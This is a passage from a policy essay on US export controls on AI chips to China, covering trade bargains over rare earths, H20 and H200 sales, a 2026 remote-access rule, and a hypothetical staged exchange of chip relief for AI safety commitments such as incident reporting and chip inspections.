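The Trump administration tried to trigger snapback in 2020, but most Council members said that a country that had left the deal could not use it. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the option expired. On 19 September, only four of the Council's 15 members voted to continue the relief, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

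The mechanism worked as designed, and neither Russia nor China could block it. But both declared the sanctions void, and China, which was buying around 90% of Iran's exported oil, had little reason to stop buying it. American chip controls depend less on other countries' cooperation, since the United States can threaten to cut off any foreign company that uses its technology.

Snapback also came very late, after Iran had been over the limits for six years and Israel and the United States had bombed its enrichment sites that June. This was partly because snapback restored every UN sanction at once. Using it against a modest violation would have destroyed what remained of the deal, so the Europeans held back while the violations grew. An agreement on chips would need small penalties as well as a large one.

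### Chips for magnets

Washington has already bargained over chip exports several times, mostly to obtain rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in cars and missiles. China refines about 90% of the world's supply.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell China the H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths the same month, and some car factories ran short of magnets. In late May the US government cut off China's access to chip-design software, then restored it in early July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth exports.

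Later in July, the US government gave Nvidia permission to resume H20 sales. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had put that "in the trade deal with the magnets". In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such chip sales to China.

The Chinese government then discouraged companies from buying H20s. Lutnick had said on television that the aim was to sell enough of them for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack", which reportedly offended officials in Beijing. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

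A larger bargain followed the same pattern. On 29 September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later China announced broad new controls on rare earths. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, and each agreed to suspend his country's new restrictions.

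Under the deal described in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would buy at least 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and end its investigations of American chip companies. The United States would cut one tariff by ten percentage points and leave others suspended until 10 November 2026.

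BIS wrote an end date for its concession into the regulation. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025), the ownership rule would return on 10 November 2026 without any further decision. This is similar to snapback but simpler, because no one has to allege a violation.

### H200 sales and a 25% payment

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip than the H20, and that the US government would collect 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which is probably why the chips had to go from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where they incurred a 25% import tariff, before going on to China.

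BIS set out the other conditions in January 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would now judge applications one by one instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) summarises what an exporter had to show:

- American customers would not go short, and shipments to China would stay below half the quantity sold for use in the United States.
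- The Chinese buyer screened its own customers.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips' performance and security.

By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), citing a congressional committee's figures, puts Tencent's share at 150,000 and Alibaba's at 75,000. The Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

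Most of these chips never reached a Chinese data centre. Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Reuters reported that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and was no longer shipping any, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She did not explain why shipments had stopped. Three days later, Bessent said he expected the policy of allowing the sales to continue.

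The figure of 600,000 chips for Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's revenue from China that quarter, and Nvidia describes its shipments as limited. Nvidia may not have completed the sale of most of the chips, or the figure may be too high.

If the figure is right, though, the chips' combined theoretical top speed is about seven times that of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. American export rules count Hong Kong as part of China, so if Chinese buyers own the chips, Beijing alone decides when they are used.

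### No relief for AI safety

In none of these bargains did Washington publicly ask for a step on AI safety.

| American relief | What the United States obtained | AI safety step |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software, July 2025 | Faster rare-earth exports | None |
| H20 sales, July 2025 | Magnets, then 15% of revenue | None |
| Ownership rule suspended, November 2025 | China's new rare-earth controls suspended | None |
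| H200 sales, January 2026 | 25% tariff, a volume limit, screening and testing | None |

The White House's list from Busan mentions neither AI safety nor sales of AI chips. BIS (2026) announced the H200 policy and gave strengthening "the American technology ecosystem" as a reason. The policy required the buyer to screen its customers and the chip to undergo laboratory tests, but it did not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities or report an accident.

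Neither government's published sentence on the AI incident channel mentions chips or any other reward. Trump and Xi could have a private understanding that links the channel to such a reward, but nothing in either government's conduct since September suggests one.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in other countries, such as Malaysia. BIS had advised that export rules did not cover renting out computing because it was a service. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to send chips to any data centre outside the United States that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing. It also applies to 21 other countries under American arms restrictions and to Macau.

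BIS measures the amount in total processing performance (TPP), a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The threshold is 12 million. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 H100s or H200s would exceed it, as would 334 of the newer B200s.

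That limit is low. At the speeds assumed earlier, 758 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about two months, but a run of 10²⁵ operations would take them more than six months.

Companies that sell chips to a data centre must now find out who rents them. If the operator won't tell them, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold needs permission even if it bought its chips years ago, and one that was already doing so must get a licence within 90 days. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops.

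BIS went further for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It required a licence for advanced chips regardless of who uses them, because it considers smuggling through those countries likely. American-owned data centres there are exempt if their suppliers report each month.

Oddly, the rule's text does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American data centre, because those chips have not been exported. The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because the agency thought it needed one, and Congress has not done so.

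Chinese companies may care more that BIS now says a 2023 rule already covered data centres where a Chinese company used more than half the computing. BIS wants companies that broke the rule to report themselves, though many had thought the arrangement was lawful. Companies that have just learned they may never have had permission will not concede much in return for new permission.

The relief also changed under the same president. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, an unusual admission for the agency that issued it. Lutnick had wanted a less restrictive approach. The Los Angeles Times reported that Trump, asked about the dispute, told reporters that one view was "you don't want to insult China" and that neither view was wrong.

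### The threat of retaliation and the January deadline

China's commerce ministry responded on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted, but did not name any. A week later, China instead extended its suspension of controls on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027, as Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports. The suspension had been about to expire. All three metals have military uses.

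The trade truce agreed in Busan was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but on 23 September Bessent announced that it would continue until 10 January 2027. He also said that China was buying the promised soybeans but falling short on other farm goods, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026).

The truce therefore has measurable steps and an end date, like the Iran deal, but no inspectors and no agreed response if one side falls short. Washington renewed its relief while complaining that China had not done all it promised. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University, a former adviser to China's foreign ministry, was relaxed about the short extension. He said the United States could not end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in two months and would keep asking for them, according to Finance.ua's *США та Китай продовжили торговельне перемир’я до 2027 року*.

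Several deadlines now fall close together:

| Date in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10 January | The truce expires, as does China's pause on its rare-earth controls |
| 19 January | Public comments on the remote-access rule close |
| 27 January | China's suspension of controls on the three metals ends |
| 17 February | Data centres already renting to Chinese companies above the threshold need a licence |

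From the last date, Washington will have to decide for the first time, data centre by data centre, how much computing Chinese companies may rent, and it could attach conditions.

### Relief that can be taken back

Under the earlier test, a country can expect to lose more than it gains by cheating if the chance of detection exceeds G/(G + L), where G is the gain from cheating unnoticed and L is the loss if caught. Export-control relief increases L by giving the country something to lose, but only if the relief can still be withheld or withdrawn.

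Suppose the relief is worth 30 to China and cheating would gain it 10. Before any chips arrive, China would lose all 30 if caught, so a 25% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Once half the chips have arrived, China can lose only 15, and the chance needed rises to 40%. When 90% have arrived, it is 77%. Selling in quarterly batches slows this rise but doesn't prevent it, since after the last batch the US can withhold only later sales. The delivered chips may also help China cheat, which would increase its gain from cheating.

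Other kinds of relief keep more of their value as a threat.

| Relief | If Washington ends it | What China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Future deliveries stop | Every delivered chip, probably for years of use |
| Computing rented abroad | Access stops the same day | Any models already trained |
| Chip-design software | Updates and renewals stop | Finished designs |
| A rule suspended until a set date | The rule returns | Whatever it bought in the meantime |

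Rented computing is easily the best of these for the United States, with the serious exception that a Chinese company could copy home any models it trained. At the same assumed speeds, 5,000 H100s rented for six months could complete a training run of about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, some 20 times as many as DeepSeek-V3's training used. If the company used the same chips only to answer customers' questions, it would keep almost nothing once access was cut off. A licence could therefore let companies run finished models but not train new ones. The data centre could enforce that by connecting the chips in small groups with slow links between them.

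Rented computing appeals to Washington because access is easy to withdraw, but this also makes it unattractive to Beijing. A company that builds its service on rented foreign chips can lose that service overnight, and it must put its model on machines that someone else controls. European companies hesitated to invest in Iran even while the nuclear deal was in force, partly because they feared that sanctions would return. If relief is too easy to withdraw, nobody will plan around it, and Beijing won't offer much in return.

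Unlike Iran, though, China could respond by withdrawing a concession of its own. If Washington ended the relief without cause, Beijing could let its rare-earth licences lapse the same week. The two governments already link their concessions informally by giving them similar end dates. For China, this link may be a better guarantee than a treaty, because it doesn't depend on who wins the next American election.

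### A staged exchange, as an illustration

No government has proposed the following exchange, and all the numbers in it are invented. Both countries would take each step. China would also get export-control relief because it has far less computing power than the United States, and it would keep exporting rare earths for as long as the relief lasted.

| Stage | Step | Evidence | American relief | Trigger for reversal |
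|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six months | Make AI companies report serious incidents within 24 hours, and test the AI incident channel daily | The published rules and the test log | Licences for named Chinese companies to rent 5,000 H100-equivalents each, only to run finished models | China repeals its rule or misses a week of tests |
| 2: one year | Exchange lists of AI data centres above 50 megawatts | Satellite images | The limit rises to 20,000 | An unlisted site that China can't explain within 30 days |
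| 3: one year, renewable | Let inspectors check 300 randomly chosen chips against a register, at short notice | The chips' signed replies | Some training on rented chips, with recorders on the network cables | China refuses access or can't account for missing chips |

The first stage exchanges small steps for limited export-control relief, so either government could abandon it without losing much. It would also show whether Chinese companies want computing power on these terms. The evidence is weakest at this stage, because a published rule doesn't prove that companies obey it, and a month with no reported accidents could mean either that none happened or that companies didn't report them.

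The triggers should tolerate small errors, because routine replacement of faulty chips would leave some wrong entries in the register. After a single mismatch, the United States should ask China for an explanation and give it a few days to produce the broken chip. If the answer were unsatisfactory, the United States would first freeze new contracts. It would cut off existing ones only if China still refused to explain. The United States would then have a penalty it was willing to use, which the Europeans lacked for six years.

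Each stage would lapse at the end of its term unless both governments renewed it. That protects the United States if nobody can agree on whether China cheated. But it has the same weakness as the Iran waivers, which forced a sceptical president to reapprove the deal every few months. One-year terms would be less fragile than 120-day terms.

Warnings through the AI incident channel should continue even if the rest of the exchange breaks down.

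### Whether to put chips on the table

American officials say export controls are not negotiable. Greer, the US trade representative, said after the New York talks in September that export controls weren't on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. MacCarthy and Schonander also want to keep export controls separate from AI talks, as does McGuire.

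Opponents of export-control relief have a good argument when it comes to the steps now under discussion. China benefits from being warned about a runaway agent and from testing its own models, so Washington shouldn't have to offer relief for either. If it did, Beijing would have a reason to withhold the next warning until it got something in return. More chips would also mean more powerful Chinese models, which is at odds with the aim of making AI safer. And many members of Congress would attack any such trade, which might end the dialogue as well.

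In practice, the separation is less strict. Bessent and He discuss chips, tariffs and AI risks in the same round of meetings. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials "will certainly bring them up" whatever the Americans say.

The case for using relief is stronger for steps that China would not take for its own reasons, such as admitting chip inspectors. Remler calls the restrictions the key obstacle to China's progress in AI, and the United States has little else to offer that Beijing wants as much. Washington has also been giving relief anyway, with BIS approving nearly 880,000 chips in return for a tariff and some paperwork. If it is willing to allow sales on those terms, it could at least have asked for incident reporting as well. Someone who opposes all sales can reject this argument, but the Trump administration can't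 easily do so because it has already approved some.

China's government argues that new controls undermine the dialogue. Its foreign ministry called the November rule "typical economic coercion" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The timing looked bad because the rule came three days before a summit at which the two sides were due to discuss AI. A deeper difficulty is that American officials ask China to describe its data centres and its failures while other officials in the same government look for weaknesses in its chip supply. A Chinese engineer might wonder whether those officials will see the answers too.

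The claim that Washington broke an understanding is harder to support. The American text from Busan suspends one export rule but does not bar new ones. The November rule also did not stop the two leaders from meeting and, on Bessent's account, agreeing that humans should be involved in military decisions. But neither government announced any progress on the AI incident channel, and outsiders cannot tell whether the rule was the reason.

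Others doubt that relief is still worth much to China. Beijing refused most of the H200s available to it because it wants its companies to depend on Huawei. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them. As Chinese factories improve, each year of delay makes the offer less attractive. In the example above, reducing the value of relief to China from 30 to 10 raises the chance of detection needed to deter cheating from 25% to 50%.

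China is a long way from that point in quantity. By May, BIS had approved chips equivalent to at least 250,000 of Nvidia's B300s, well above the highest estimate of Huawei's entire output for 2026. Chinese companies are also keener on foreign computing than their government is. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. No Chinese executive seems to have complained as loudly about losing the H200, an older chip that Beijing was already keeping out. If Washington ever offers relief in return for safety steps, letting Chinese companies rent newer chips would probably appeal to them more than letting them buy older ones, and would be easier to stop.
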